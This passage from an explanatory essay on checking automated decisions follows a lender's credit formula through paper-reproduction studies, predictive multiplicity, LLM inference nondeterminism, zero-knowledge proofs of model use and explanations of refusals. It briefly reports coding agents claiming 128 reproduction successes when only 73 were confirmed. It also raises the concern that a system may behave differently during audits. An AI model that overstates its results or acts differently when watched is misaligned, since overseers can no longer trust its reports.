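The best results come to about 30 per cent when weighted by how common each kind of release was. That is far below the 64 per cent estimate for 2024, but the two figures measure different things. Salunkhe and colleagues required each run to produce the reported number, within a tolerance, and they blame many failures on the agents. In 63 of 400 runs, the agent rewrote the method without checking any part of it against the paper. In another 76, it followed the method faithfully and still missed the number, and nobody knows whether the cause was the agent, chance or the paper. Agents claimed 128 successes, but the grader confirmed only 73.

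Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so stronger agents may do better. But full success is still rare in newer tests. In *PAPERBENCHX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave ten frontier agent configurations 93 tasks from 12 research areas. The best configuration fully reproduced 13, though it earned 59 per cent of the available partial credit. In social science, *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) found that when the strongest models worked without the original code, more than 40 per cent of the estimates they produced exactly matched the originals.

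The largest reproduction attempt took place in the summer of 2026, when 1,221 participants and their coding agents examined 2,226 papers accepted at ICML in 19 days. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that they verified at least one claim in 51 per cent of the papers and fully reproduced 266, or 12 per cent. In 23 per cent, at least one claim turned out false or contested. Some authors confirmed the errors and began corrections, but some refutations were wrong, and teams got conflicting results on 242 papers. Many other cases remained unresolved because materials were missing or the tests were too small. ICML 2026 Agent Repro offered early participants $20 each in computing credit (*Reproducing ICML 2026*, 2026), which covers little of the computing needed to test a claim that depends on training a large model.

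### What cheap attempts can't reach

In the RECLAIM experiment, an attempt cost about $12 on average, and each confirmed reproduction cost $66, including failed attempts. Gundersen and colleagues had allowed up to a week of skilled work per study. Agents also more than halved the time people needed to reproduce a paper in a small randomised experiment by Nadgir and colleagues. At these prices, a journal could try to reproduce every paper it accepts and ask the authors about failures before publication. This would probably reveal missing settings like those in the mammography paper within a day.

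A failed attempt by an agent isn't yet evidence against a paper, because agents often fail for reasons unrelated to it. Someone still has to investigate the failure, and the cost of that person's time doesn't fall as fast as the cost of running agents. A successful attempt doesn't rule out data leakage unless the agent also examines how the researchers prepared and split the data.

Cheaper computing also doesn't give outsiders access to data, code or models that their owners keep private. Salunkhe and colleagues excluded papers that depended on paid or closed models, and papers whose data or code required permission to access. An agent could recompute the lender's 15 per cent for a few dollars, but only if the lender handed over its records. The language model that the lender bought to read bank statements is even harder to reproduce, because hardly any large developer describes its training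 data well enough for others to recreate them, according to the 2025 transparency index. Outsiders can still check a closed model's reported accuracy with their own test cases, as long as the company offers that version.

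## Would the same person get the same decision twice?

Even if an auditor confirmed the lender's 15 per cent error rate, the refused applicant wouldn't know whether the lender would refuse her again. That depends on whether the lender reruns the decision or retrains the model. Rerunning means feeding the same application to the same stored model, which will give her a score of −0.24 again, apart from rounding errors too small to affect the decision. Retraining means running the training process again and using the resulting model, which may approve her.

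### A model that is just as accurate

Training usually involves chance. A neural network's weights start at random values, and the training program processes the records a few at a time, in random order. Both affect the final weights. So does the random choice of which borrowers to set aside for testing, because it changes the training data. For a formula as simple as the lender's, the starting values and the order hardly matter if training runs long enough, because a given set of records normally has one best set of weights. The choice of test borrowers can still change the weights.

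Suppose the lender trains again on a different random selection of its past borrowers and gets this formula:

z = 0.10 × income − 0.20 × debt + 0.30 × years of credit history − 1.0

The new model makes exactly as many mistakes on the test borrowers as the old one. The refused applicant still has an income of 30, a debt of 12 and two years of history, but she now scores 3.0 − 2.4 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.2, and the lender approves her.

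Other applicants lose when the lender retrains its model. A man with an income of 12, a debt of 10 and five years of history scores −0.19 on the old formula. The lender tells him to cut his debt to 9, which would raise his score to 0.03. He does, but the lender has retrained in the meantime, and he scores −0.1 on the new formula. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) warns that advice based on one model can become worthless when the developer updates it.

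The lender could make training repeatable by fixing the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. But then whether the applicant gets the loan may depend on which seed the lender picks. Many developers use 42, a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, as Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-42*.

### How many people it affects

Predictive multiplicity means that several models are about equally accurate overall but decide some cases differently. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proposed two ways to measure it. Both compare the model a developer would normally use with its "competing models", which are all the models of the same type whose error rate is at most slightly higher, say by one percentage point. Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different decision from at least one competing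 model. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that would change if the developer switched to a single competing model.

Suppose the lender tests its formula on 100 borrowers and finds only two competing models. One would change the decisions on 10 borrowers, and the other would change them on 12 others. Ambiguity is 22 per cent, because 22 borrowers would get a different decision from one of the competing models. Discrepancy is 12 per cent, because switching to either model would change at most 12 decisions.

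Accuracy limits discrepancy. When two models disagree about whether somebody will repay, one of them must be wrong, so they can't disagree about more people than they misjudge between them:

discrepancy ≤ 2 × error rate of the original model + tolerance

With an error rate of 20 per cent and a tolerance of one percentage point, switching models could change at most 41 per cent of decisions. This limit is higher when people are harder to predict, because the models make more errors.

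Marx and colleagues calculated both measures for simple scoring models similar to the lender's, on eight datasets about American defendants and released prisoners. With a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity ranged from 4 to 53 per cent. On ProPublica's records of rearrests in Broward County, ambiguity was 44 per cent and discrepancy 17 per cent.

These figures describe the worst case. To calculate ambiguity, Marx and colleagues searched for the most accurate model that would reverse the decision for each person, running a separate search each time. A developer would rarely come across such models by accident. When they trained 1,100 models by varying ordinary settings, ambiguity on the same records was 10 per cent and discrepancy was 7 per cent. The worst-case figures matter more if somebody might deliberately choose a model to get a particular result.

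Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured something closer to ordinary retraining. They repeatedly drew random samples from the same training data, trained a model on each sample, and checked how often the models agreed about each person. Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two of the models, picked at random, give a person the same result:

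self-consistency = 1 − 2ab / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of models, a is the number that decide one way, and b is the number that decide the other. Self-consistency is 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. If 60 of 101 models refuse an applicant and 41 approve her, self-consistency is 0.51.

Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on the Broward County data. These were their own models, not the COMPAS program. About half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter, the models split almost evenly, so the prediction was essentially a coin flip. On a dataset for predicting people's incomes, by contrast, most people's self-consistency was above 0.9. Error rates for the same demographic group also varied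 widely between models, so an auditor who compares groups using one trained model may find a gap that another training run would not reproduce.

A study of a system in use found less disagreement. Since 2009, prisons in Catalonia have used a program called RisCanvi to estimate whether inmates will return to prison after release. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 possible replacements with similar accuracy and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed about 91 per cent of people on average. All 78 agreed about nearly 70 per cent, so the choice of model affected the result for more than 500 people. The models gave quite different weights to the same facts, but they mostly disagreed about people close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo suggest that disagreement may have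 been lower because they accepted only models in which progress in rehabilitation lowers the risk score and error rates are similar across groups, which rules out many odd models.

### When a person makes the final decision

A different score changes a decision only if someone acts on it. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They trained two similarly accurate models on slightly different past data to predict who would be admitted. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, from a model chosen at random. The models gave different scores to over 70 per cent of applicants, yet showing the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two scores were far apart.

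That is good evidence that skilled staff can compensate for this kind of noise, but the conditions made it easier. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university never used the score as a cut-off. At the lender, by contrast, a score of −0.24 leads directly to a refusal. Lee and colleagues also cite research from Virginia, where judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores.

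### Whether the applicant has a complaint

According to *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an isolated arbitrary decision is not wrong unless it violates some other right. A lender picks a model to make money and, on this view, has no duty to applicants to pick well. An applicant whom one lender refuses because of an accident of training can try another. This defence is weaker if many lenders use the same model or train on the same records, because the same accident could then lead to refusals everywhere. *Systemizing Multiplicity* makes a related point about job seekers, who can usually apply to several companies.

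*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* is about medicine, where trying elsewhere is harder. It argues that relying on one of several equally good models exposes some patients to effectively arbitrary and potentially harmful results, and that patients can't meaningfully consent to a decision whose rationale varies unpredictably between those models. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) argues from law and hiring data that such arbitrariness harms individuals. It has no real legal cases to discuss, which it suggests is because the public doesn't know how arbitrary the choice of model can be.

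Whether she has a complaint depends on what the lender has to justify. It can justify using a model with this accuracy if it has nothing better, but not preferring the formula that refuses her to the one that approves her, because the two are equally good by its own measure. She has no complaint if applicants are entitled only to a sensible procedure. But if she is entitled to a reason for her own refusal, the fact that the lender happened to train this formula is a poor one, and it would be an even poorer reason for a decision about prison.

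### What the lender could do about it

Suppose the lender trains 101 equally accurate models, of which 60 refuse the applicant and 41 approve her.

| What the lender does | What happens to her |
|---|---|
| Uses one model | Depends on which one it trained |
| Takes a majority vote | Refused |
| Picks a model at random for each applicant | Approved with a chance of 41 per cent |
| Abstains when the models disagree too much | A loan officer decides |
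| Uses the model most favourable to her | Approved |

A majority vote is steadier than a single model and often more accurate. But if the models split 51 to 50, another 101 could easily reverse the result. Cooper and colleagues therefore let the program abstain when self-consistency is too low. With their cut-off of 0.75, at least 87 of 101 models must agree before it gives an answer. On the income data, the error rate was close to 40 per cent for the predictions it withheld and 8 per cent for the rest.

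Abstaining can create a lot of work, because somebody has to decide the remaining cases. With random forests on the Broward County data, the program would set aside almost half the people. A stricter lender might abstain whenever any competing model disagreed, but *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) points out that the share of abstentions would then equal the ambiguity. Cooper and colleagues also tried taking majority votes within groups of models before comparing the groups. The program then abstained less often, but its error rate on the income data rose from 8 to 14 per cent.

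Singh and Castillo prefer to give each inmate the lowest risk score that any of the models produces, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. This cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated as likely to reoffend from 43 per cent with a single scoring model to 28 per cent. It also raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17 to 31 per cent, although RisCanvi misses 84 per cent. A lender that approved every applicant accepted by at least one model would presumably make more bad loans. It would also have to decide how many models to train, since each additional model can increase approvals but never reduce them.

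Choosing at random reflects how close some cases are, but Singh and Castillo cite research finding that people often dislike it. If many lenders share the same models, random choice helps applicants whom some of the models favour, because they would eventually get a loan somewhere. Averaging could have the opposite effect, because lenders with similar data would probably all refuse the same people.

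Marx and colleagues don't recommend one remedy for every case, but they want developers to report ambiguity and discrepancy as routinely as error rates, so that the people affected can have a say in choosing the model. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) similarly proposes using multiplicity to describe how well a system performs for one person, which an overall error rate doesn't measure.

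### Sums that depend on their order

Rerunning a stored model leaves out the chance involved in training, but the result can still change because computers round. In the standard format, called double precision, a number has about 16 significant digits. The order of a sum can then change its result:

(0.1 + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ = 0

0.1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) = 0.1

Just above 10¹⁶, the format can store only every second whole number, so the computer rounds 10¹⁶ + 0.1 back to 10¹⁶ and loses the 0.1 before the subtraction.

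This could affect even the lender's formula. An applicant with an income of 33, a debt of 12 and two years of history has a score of exactly 0. If the program adds the terms in the order of the original formula, it gets 0 and approves her. If it adds the credit history before subtracting the debt, it gets about −0.0000000000000002 and refuses her. Only applicants exactly on the threshold are at risk, and the lender could remove the problem by calculating in whole hundredths.

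### Other people's requests

A language model adds up far more numbers for each word, usually with fewer digits, and the order of those sums can depend on how many other people are using it. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces the effect to batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together to save time. The programs that do the arithmetic on its chips divide up the sums differently for different batch sizes, and so round differently. A user can't know how busy the server is, so the result seems to her to change for no reason.

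The change from a rounding difference is usually too small to notice. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When random sampling is switched off, by setting the "temperature" to 0, it always picks the token with the highest score. But if two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher, and the model then bases the rest of its output on a different text.

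Thinking Machines asked a large open model 1,000 times to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, at temperature 0, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. The model then gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 of them and "New York City" in the other eight.

That difference is harmless, but suppose the lender uses a bought-in language model to estimate the applicant's income from her bank statements, which show a monthly payment of 300 from her sister. If the model classifies the payment as a gift, it estimates her income at 30 thousand, and she scores −0.24. If it classifies the payment as wages, the estimate is 33.6 thousand, and she passes with 0.048. If the two classifications are nearly tied, whether she gets the loan could depend on how many other people are using the server.

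Thinking Machines solved the problem by making the arithmetic add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 55, and improving one component reduced it to 42.

Later measurements show that the slowdown depends on the workload. A server tested by Gond and colleagues at Microsoft Research produced 931 tokens per second when it processed 11 ordinary requests together. When one of the 11 had to be repeatable, the whole batch had to use the slower arithmetic, and output fell to 415 tokens per second. *CoRun* (2026) found that one operation, matrix multiplication, could be up to 36.2 times slower.

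Other methods need less computation. Gond and colleagues generate text with the fast method, recheck it in batches of a fixed size, and redo anything that doesn't match. More than half of the requests needed no correction. *CoRun* fills every batch to the same size, so the size never varies while the model is generating text.

An answer that is repeatable on one machine may change on another. *DiFR* (2025) notes that fixing the arithmetic works only while the model, software and device stay the same, but real services often mix several types of chip. Some large models also send each token to only a few specialised parts of the network, and which parts it reaches can depend on other users' text. According to *Vosti* (2026), the software that schedules requests and stores earlier calculations must also behave consistently. The problem is worst for models that reason at length before answering,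 where *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that small early differences can grow into different chains of reasoning.

### How often a decision changes

Different wording doesn't always mean a different decision. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) used a small language model to make 204,204 yes-or-no predictions about income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission. They kept the model, records and thresholds fixed and changed only how the computer did the arithmetic or ran the model.

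Careful 32-bit arithmetic gave the same decisions as more precise 64-bit arithmetic in every case, on three kinds of chip. A faster setting, which rounds numbers before multiplying them, changed 41 decisions on one chip and 39 on another, all close to the threshold. Only about 22 decisions changed on both chips, so the chip partly determined whose result changed. None of these settings changed any decision by logistic regression, the type of model closest to the lender's formula.

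Compressing numbers to 8 bits, which many services do to save money, had a much larger effect. It changed 1,789 of 69,370 mortgage decisions, or 2.6 per cent. These changes don't come from arithmetic alone, because compression also rounds the model's stored weights. With a larger language model, compression raised the share of people predicted to be employed from 45 to 54 per cent. The compressed model then passed two tests for equal treatment of men and women that it had failed in 32-bit form. But it again failed one of the tests when Zhang and Chu held the number of people it selected constant, so they don't conclude that compression made it fairer. The practical danger for the lender is that a provider could switch to a cheaper number format without mentioning it.

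### What a rerun needs

To rerun a decision that involved a language model, the lender would have to log:

- the input exactly as the system received it, such as the bank statement file
- the preprocessing, including the version of any code that rounds or converts figures
- the model version, with a copy of the weights if the lender can get one
- the full prompt, including instructions that the lender's own software adds
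- the settings, such as the temperature and the maximum length of the answer
- the random seed, if sampling was on
- any documents the system retrieved, as they read at the time
- the results of any tools it used, such as a search or a query to a credit bureau

Even this may not be enough for an exact match. Zhang and Chu would also record the chip type, number formats, software versions and batching settings. They admit that none of their own records met this standard. A customer who uses a model over the internet can't verify most of these details.

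The lender should also log the language model's output. If the lender has recorded that the model estimated her income at 30 thousand, it can repeat the rest of the decision exactly, even if the model would now give a different estimate. But the lender then has to protect a growing store of bank statements and other private data.

A log is less useful once the provider retires the model, because the lender can no longer rerun the decision even if it knows the exact version and prompt. The lender could avoid this by choosing a model with published weights and keeping a copy, along with the old software and perhaps an old chip.

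Decisions made by agents, which take a series of actions by themselves, are even harder to reproduce. Suppose the lender's agent checks on the applicant's employer by reading the company's website, and the company changes the page before she complains. The lender can replay a saved copy, but if the agent clicks on a different link this time, there is no saved page to show it. If the agent also submits forms, a rerun on the live site might send a second enquiry to the credit bureau. A full record of what the agent saw and did is therefore more useful than a rerun.

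The lender keeps all these records itself. It could rerun the application in front of an auditor and show that the stored model refuses the applicant, but she would still have to take the lender's word that this model was in use on the day of the original decision.

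## Can a decision be checked without revealing the model?

The refused applicant wants to know whether the lender used the same rule for her as for everyone else. The lender could publish its formula and every application, but competitors would copy the formula, and the applications are private. Publishing only the formula wouldn't be enough, because she couldn't tell whether the lender had used it in her case. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that a company can prove, without disclosing its code, that it used the same rule for everyone.

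Kroll and colleagues call the property that the lender would prove "procedural regularity". It means that the lender settled on its rule before it knew who would apply, used that rule every time, and can reproduce each decision from the rule and the application. If the rule involves chance, nobody with an interest in the result may control the draw. To prove this, they rely mainly on two cryptographic tools, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs.

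### A sealed envelope

A commitment is a short string of characters computed from the file that holds the lender's formula. It works like a sealed envelope left with somebody else, in that the lender can't change the formula inside and nobody else can read it. The lender can print the string in a newspaper to establish the date.

One simple way to make a commitment is to hash the file together with a long random number. Without the random number, a competitor could guess what was in the file. The lender's formula has only four numbers, and if each could take 1,000 values, there would be a trillion possible formulas, few enough for a fast computer to hash them all and find the match. The random number adds far too many combinations to try. It also serves as the opening key: the lender hands it over with the formula, and anyone can hash the two again and compare the result with the string in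 the newspaper. In practice, nobody can find a different formula and key that give the same string.

The lender could still seal nonsense in the envelope or refuse to open it. Kroll and colleagues suggest that a court could then assume the worst about the contents, as courts sometimes do when someone destroys evidence. But while the envelope stays shut, the applicant learns nothing about her own case, so the lender also needs a zero-knowledge proof.

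### Proving a sum without showing it

In a zero-knowledge proof, one party (the prover) convinces another (the verifier) that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It has three properties:

- Completeness: if the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure, the verifier accepts it.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, a cheating prover has almost no chance of getting it accepted.
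- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns only that the statement is true.

Soundness comes from random checks. Suppose the lender has correctly recorded the applicant's debt as 9, so her score is 0.42, but it wants to refuse her and claims the formula gives −0.24. In hundredths, her income adds 240, her debt subtracts 198, and the formula's constant cancels the 70 from her credit history. The true total is 42, but the lender claims it is −24.

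The verifier asks for a straight line whose height is the first term at x = 0 and the second term at x = 1. The true line is 240 − 438x, but its two heights add up to 42. To support its claim, the lender has to send a different line whose heights add up to −24, such as 240 − 504x. The verifier then picks a random x, say 5, and asks the lender what value the committed figures give at that point. This requires a type of commitment that the lender can open at one point at a time and that prevents it from lying about the value. The committed figures give −1,950 and the false line gives −2,280, so the verifier rejects the claim.

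Two different lines share at most one point, so the lender's cheating goes undetected only if the verifier picks that point. In systems that use 256-bit numbers, the verifier chooses from about 10⁷⁷ points.

This is a two-term version of the sumcheck protocol. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes sumcheck as one of the main building blocks of proofs about neural networks. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds. My version would reveal the lender's figures, because the verifier can read them off the line. Real systems prevent this by masking the values with random numbers. The lender also has to prove that it multiplied correctly and that the score is below the threshold.

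### From the application to the proof

For the lender, the whole procedure has four steps:

1. Before it takes any applications, the lender commits to its formula and threshold and publishes the commitment.
2. When the applicant applies, the lender commits to the figures it has for her.
3. The lender runs the formula, gets −0.24, refuses her and commits to that result.
4. It sends her a proof that the formula in the first commitment, applied to the figures in the second, gives the result in the third.

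She can check the proof with ordinary software, or ask a consumer organisation to do it. She and the other applicants can also each see that their proof refers to the same published commitment. If the lender had used a harsher formula for her, it couldn't have produced the proof.

The proof alone wouldn't reveal that the clerk typed 12 instead of 9, because the formula really does give −0.24 for a debt of 12. She would find the mistake only if the lender also opened the second commitment for her. For the program that counted only complete years of credit history, the result depends on what the lender committed to. It couldn't prove that the correct formula refused the applicant with 2.9 years, but if it had committed to the faulty code, the proof would be valid despite the error.

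If an applicant sues, a court can order the lender to open the first commitment, in confidence if necessary. The court can then check that the formula is the one the lender committed to.

Decisions that involve chance need an extra precaution. A lender that picks one of 101 models at random for each applicant could secretly redraw until its friends were approved. Kroll and colleagues propose computing the draw from several numbers, including one the applicant writes on her form, one the lender committed to beforehand and one from a trusted outsider. They apply this to the American diversity visa lottery, which awards 50,000 visas a year. Publishing the code of an ordinary lottery wouldn't show that officials had run it only once.

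### What it costs a lender

Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, considered a case much like the lender's, in which a financial institution has to show an auditor that its credit scores come from the approved model. They used a small neural network with 7,800 parameters and a public dataset of German borrowers. Proving one score took a desktop computer 0.74 seconds, about 110,000 times as long as the 6.7 millionths of a second it took to calculate the score. At that rate, a lender could still prove the scores for 10,000 applications in about two hours. Checking each proof took 0.15 seconds.

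These proof systems work with whole numbers, so the institution proves the result of a rounded copy of its model. Scaramuzza and colleagues say somebody has to check that the rounding error is small enough for the regulator. The error could matter to an applicant right at the threshold, although the lender's formula avoids the problem if it already calculates in whole hundredths.

The lender can also prove how it obtained its model. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) does this for XGBoost, a popular program for data in tables. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The lender commits to its records and to the finished trees, then proves that training on those records with the stated settings produces those trees.

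Repeating the training inside a proof would be very slow, so Melissaris and colleagues check the finished trees instead. They establish where each record ends up in each tree, add up the totals for every branch, and confirm that no other split would have been better. For about 30,000 credit card customers and 100 trees, the proof took 22 minutes over a fast local network and 38 minutes over a slower connection. The two computers exchanged 61 gigabytes of data. The verifier has to take part throughout, so she cannot pass the proof on for the public to check later.

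With such a proof, the lender could show that it trained its model on the 6,000 records it had committed to. An auditor still wouldn't learn about the 4,000 people missing from those records, or know whether the lender had trained dozens of models with different settings and kept the one it liked best.

Sometimes proving one property of the training is enough. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method whose differential privacy a company can prove by going through the records once, even if training goes through them many times. For a simple model and a dataset the size of a standard collection of handwritten digits, the proof took 3 hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for an earlier method. The paper also shows that black-box testing, which only queries the model, can never establish this kind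 of privacy.

### Language models

Proving the full training of a large language model is still not feasible. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image network with 10 million parameters. Proving fine-tuning, where a company adapts an existing model, is more feasible. Xia and colleagues list a system that proves one step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters in two to four minutes, so 1,000 steps would take roughly one and a half to three days.

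zkLLMPoT certifies the score that a particular model gets on text chosen by an auditor. Although "PoT" stands for "proof of training", the system doesn't prove that a company trained its model the way it claims. The auditor first decides how to measure performance, usually by how well the model predicts the next token. The company then commits to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the text, so it can't adjust the model to suit the text. Finally, the company proves the score.

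Liang and colleagues estimate that proving a result for 512 tokens of text takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They added up separate measurements of the main operations rather than timing a complete proof. The supplier of the lender's language model could use such a system to show how well the model handles bank statements chosen by the lender. The lender would learn nothing about the training data, and Liang and colleagues warn against treating the certificate as a general guarantee of a model's safety, origin or suitability.

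A company can also prove that a committed model produced a given answer. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) measured how long this took with an earlier system, zkGPT, on a machine with 192 processor cores. Generating 64 tokens with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, took 94.55 milliseconds. Proving that the model had produced them took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. Adding cores hardly helped beyond a certain point, because zkGPT builds one large proof for the whole model.

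Sanjaya and colleagues split the proof into parts that different processors can work on at the same time. Neighbouring parts share a commitment to the numbers that pass between them, so a cheating company can't change those numbers. This made proofs up to 6.84 times faster for GPT-2 and up to 3.25 times faster for image networks. Even with the largest speedup, a proof that took 147.7 seconds would take more than 20 seconds.

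Other systems have cut proving time much further. *Sable* (2026) reports 40 to 64 times less proving time per parameter and token than a 2024 system, partly because of better hardware, but its system doesn't hide the model's weights. The paper also mentions FlashProve, which has similar proving times and does hide them. The fastest entry in Xia and colleagues' review is from the vendor Attestable, which reports proving 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters on one graphics chip. At that speed, 64 tokens would take just over a second.

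Customers can't easily buy such proofs yet. *Beyond Training*, a feasibility review from September 2026, found that none of the four vendors it studied offered them as a product, and judged their cost far beyond commercially viable for the most advanced models. The newer figures suggest that its assessment may already be too pessimistic for medium-sized models.

### Cheaper ways to check

Trusted hardware slows the model down much less. The lender runs its model in a sealed-off part of a chip, which keeps the model secret and signs a statement identifying the program it ran. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite slowdowns of 1.05 to 2.13 times for image networks. But the applicant has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a flaw in the chip could expose the model and make the signed statements worthless.

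The lender could also prove only a random sample of its decisions, chosen after it has made them. Suppose it broke its own rule in 50 of 10,000 cases. An auditor who demands proofs for 1 per cent of the decisions has about a 40 per cent chance of catching at least one of the 50. If she demands proofs for 10 per cent, she will almost certainly catch at least one. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover widespread cheating, but it gives an individual applicant little assurance, because the auditor probably won't pick that applicant's case.

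Giving an auditor confidential access requires little cryptography. She can read the formula and rerun decisions. With deeper access, she can also examine the training data and internal emails, which a proof of a calculation doesn't cover. But the applicant has to trust her, and the lender could switch to another model after she leaves. Scaramuzza and colleagues compare this danger to Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which the cars' software behaved differently during tests. A one-off proof for an auditor has the same weakness. A proof sent with every decision avoids it, because the lender has to prove the result it actually gave.

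Proofs for the lender's formula take little enough computation that the lender could send one to every applicant and still let an auditor examine the data. For its bought-in language model, trusted hardware is probably more practical for now.

### A valid proof of a bad decision

Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity doesn't make a rule good. A lender could commit to a formula that penalises everyone from a certain district, apply it consistently and prove that every refusal followed it. They suggest also proving other properties, such as that a credit score would be the same if the applicant's sex were reversed. But a formula that ignores sex can still disadvantage women if, say, they have shorter credit histories because banks used to lend to their husbands. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, similarly objected that technical tools alone can't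 prevent discrimination, because its causes often lie in society rather than in the code.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) found that some certificates establish only how a model performed in an audit, although people may take them as assurance about how it will behave in use.

Even if the lender seals the formula carefully, a tester can still learn to predict its decisions if the lender's website gives a decision for any figures people enter.

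Even a flawless proof gives the applicant no reason for the refusal. She could verify that a secret formula, fixed before she applied, turned an income of 30, a debt of 12 and two years of credit history into a score of −0.24. She still wouldn't know that her debt had lowered her score, or that paying off 1.1 thousand of it would have got her the loan.

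## If a decision is documented, tested and reproducible, has it been explained?

A neural network's decision can be documented, tested and reproducible without being explained. A lender could log every calculation, let auditors test the network and rerun an applicant's refusal exactly, but the logged calculations don't always show why the network refused her. In its 2018 draft, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence wrote that understanding why neural networks behave as they do is an open challenge, and that small changes in the data can make such a system confuse a school bus with an ostrich.

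The lender can also give the applicant a reason for a decision that isn't documented, tested or reproducible. Suppose the lender lets an online chatbot decide and keeps no log, and the provider retires the model a week later. The lender tells her that her debts are too high for her income. That reason is clear, plausible and possibly true, but nobody can check it, because the obvious check is to give the same model the same application with a lower debt, and the model is gone. A rerun may therefore be the only way to test an explanation, even though it doesn't explain the decision itself.

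### What counted against her

The lender's original formula has only four numbers, so complexity can't be the reason for any difficulty in explaining it. The applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 12 and two years of credit history, and scores −0.24. The lender can't say how much each fact counted without comparing her with somebody.

Feature attribution divides the difference between her score and a reference score among the facts. If the formula adds up weighted facts, each fact's share is its weight times the difference between her value and the reference value. Her income of 30, compared with a reference income of 35, contributes 0.08 × (30 − 35) = −0.40.

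| Compared with | Income | Debt | Credit history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 35, debt 8, 5 years (score 2.09) | −0.40 | −0.88 | −1.05 | −2.33 |
| Income 45, debt 8, 3 years (score 2.19) | −1.20 | −0.88 | −0.35 | −2.43 |
| Income 30, debt 9, 1 year (score 0.07) | 0 | −0.66 | +0.35 | −0.31 |

Every row is correct, since the reference score plus the total always gives −0.24. But her short credit history matters most in the first row, and her income matters most in the second. In the third, where the lender compares her with somebody who only just passed, debt matters most and her credit history counts in her favour. The lender could reasonably call either of the first two people it compares her with typical, if one is the average of everyone who applied and the other is the average of those it approved. So it could choose which main reason to give her by choosing the comparison,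 without telling her anything false.

The same thing happens with more realistic models. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53 per cent of her available credit. Her late payments counted most against her when she was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed. When she was compared with those who had passed despite payment problems closer to hers, her heavy use of credit counted most, although neither she nor the model had changed.

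Sudjianto and Burakov also distinguish a fact's effect on the score from what the lender learns about risk from it. In their illustration, 10 per cent of people with the rest of an applicant's record default, and knowing how she uses her credit raises the rate to 20 per cent. This multiplies the odds of default by 2.25, from 0.10/0.90 to 0.20/0.80. If a record lists the same missed payment twice, the second entry adds no information, even though a formula might subtract points for both.

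### What would have changed the answer

The applicant may care less about how she compares with others than about what would have got her the loan. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving people this information through counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation names a change in the facts that would have changed the result, with all other facts staying the same. A bank can give one without describing the model's inner workings. In the paper's example, a bank refuses somebody with an income of £30,000 and says it would have offered the loan if the income had been £45,000.

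The refused applicant needed another 0.24 points. She would have got them with about 1,090 less debt (0.24 / 0.22), 3,000 more income (0.24 / 0.08), or a little over eight more months of credit history. Earning 1,500 more and owing 550 less would also have been enough. These counterfactuals don't contradict the table, because they show what would have taken her over the line, while the table's attributions show why she scored lower than somebody else.

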